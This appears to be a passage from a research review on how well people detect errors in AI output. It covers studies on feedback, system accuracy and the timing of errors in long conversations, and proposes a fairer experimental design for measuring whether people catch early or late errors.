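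It is uncertain how far the visual search results apply to chatbots. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and chatbot users rarely get such feedback. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items into categories even became more willing to call an item a target as targets became rarer.

In the closest test with AI output, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters while a simulated AI drew boxes around possible targets. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. This fits the concern that people check a reliable system less carefully. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment with text from a language model, varying only how often the model is wrong.

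### Early and late errors

There also appears to be no experiment that places the same error early in a long conversation for some people and late for others, then counts how many catch it. Existing studies of timing mostly measure trust or willingness to follow advice. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw 14 images labeled by an AI. For most participants, one label was wrong, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust after the last image, when an early error was an older memory than a late one.

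Other findings conflict on whether early or late errors damage trust more. A student project presented by the Berlin University Alliance found higher trust after an early error than after a late one, while Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early errors do more damage. In the Berlin project, the timing of the error made no difference to how closely people followed the AI's advice, and the researchers suggest that most participants may not have noticed the errors. If so, the trust ratings can't show whether timing affects detection.

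In a long conversation, users might catch early errors more often than late ones, or the reverse. They may read the first replies more carefully, but by turn 30 they may know enough about the subject to see that a reply doesn't fit. An early error is also followed by more turns in which something could expose it, such as an invoice that contradicts the cost given at turn 3. For a fair comparison, researchers would therefore need to count how many people catch the error within a fixed number of turns, as well as how many have caught it by the end. They would also need to include correct statements at the same positions, to show whether people were getting better at finding errors or just flagging more statements as the conversation went on.
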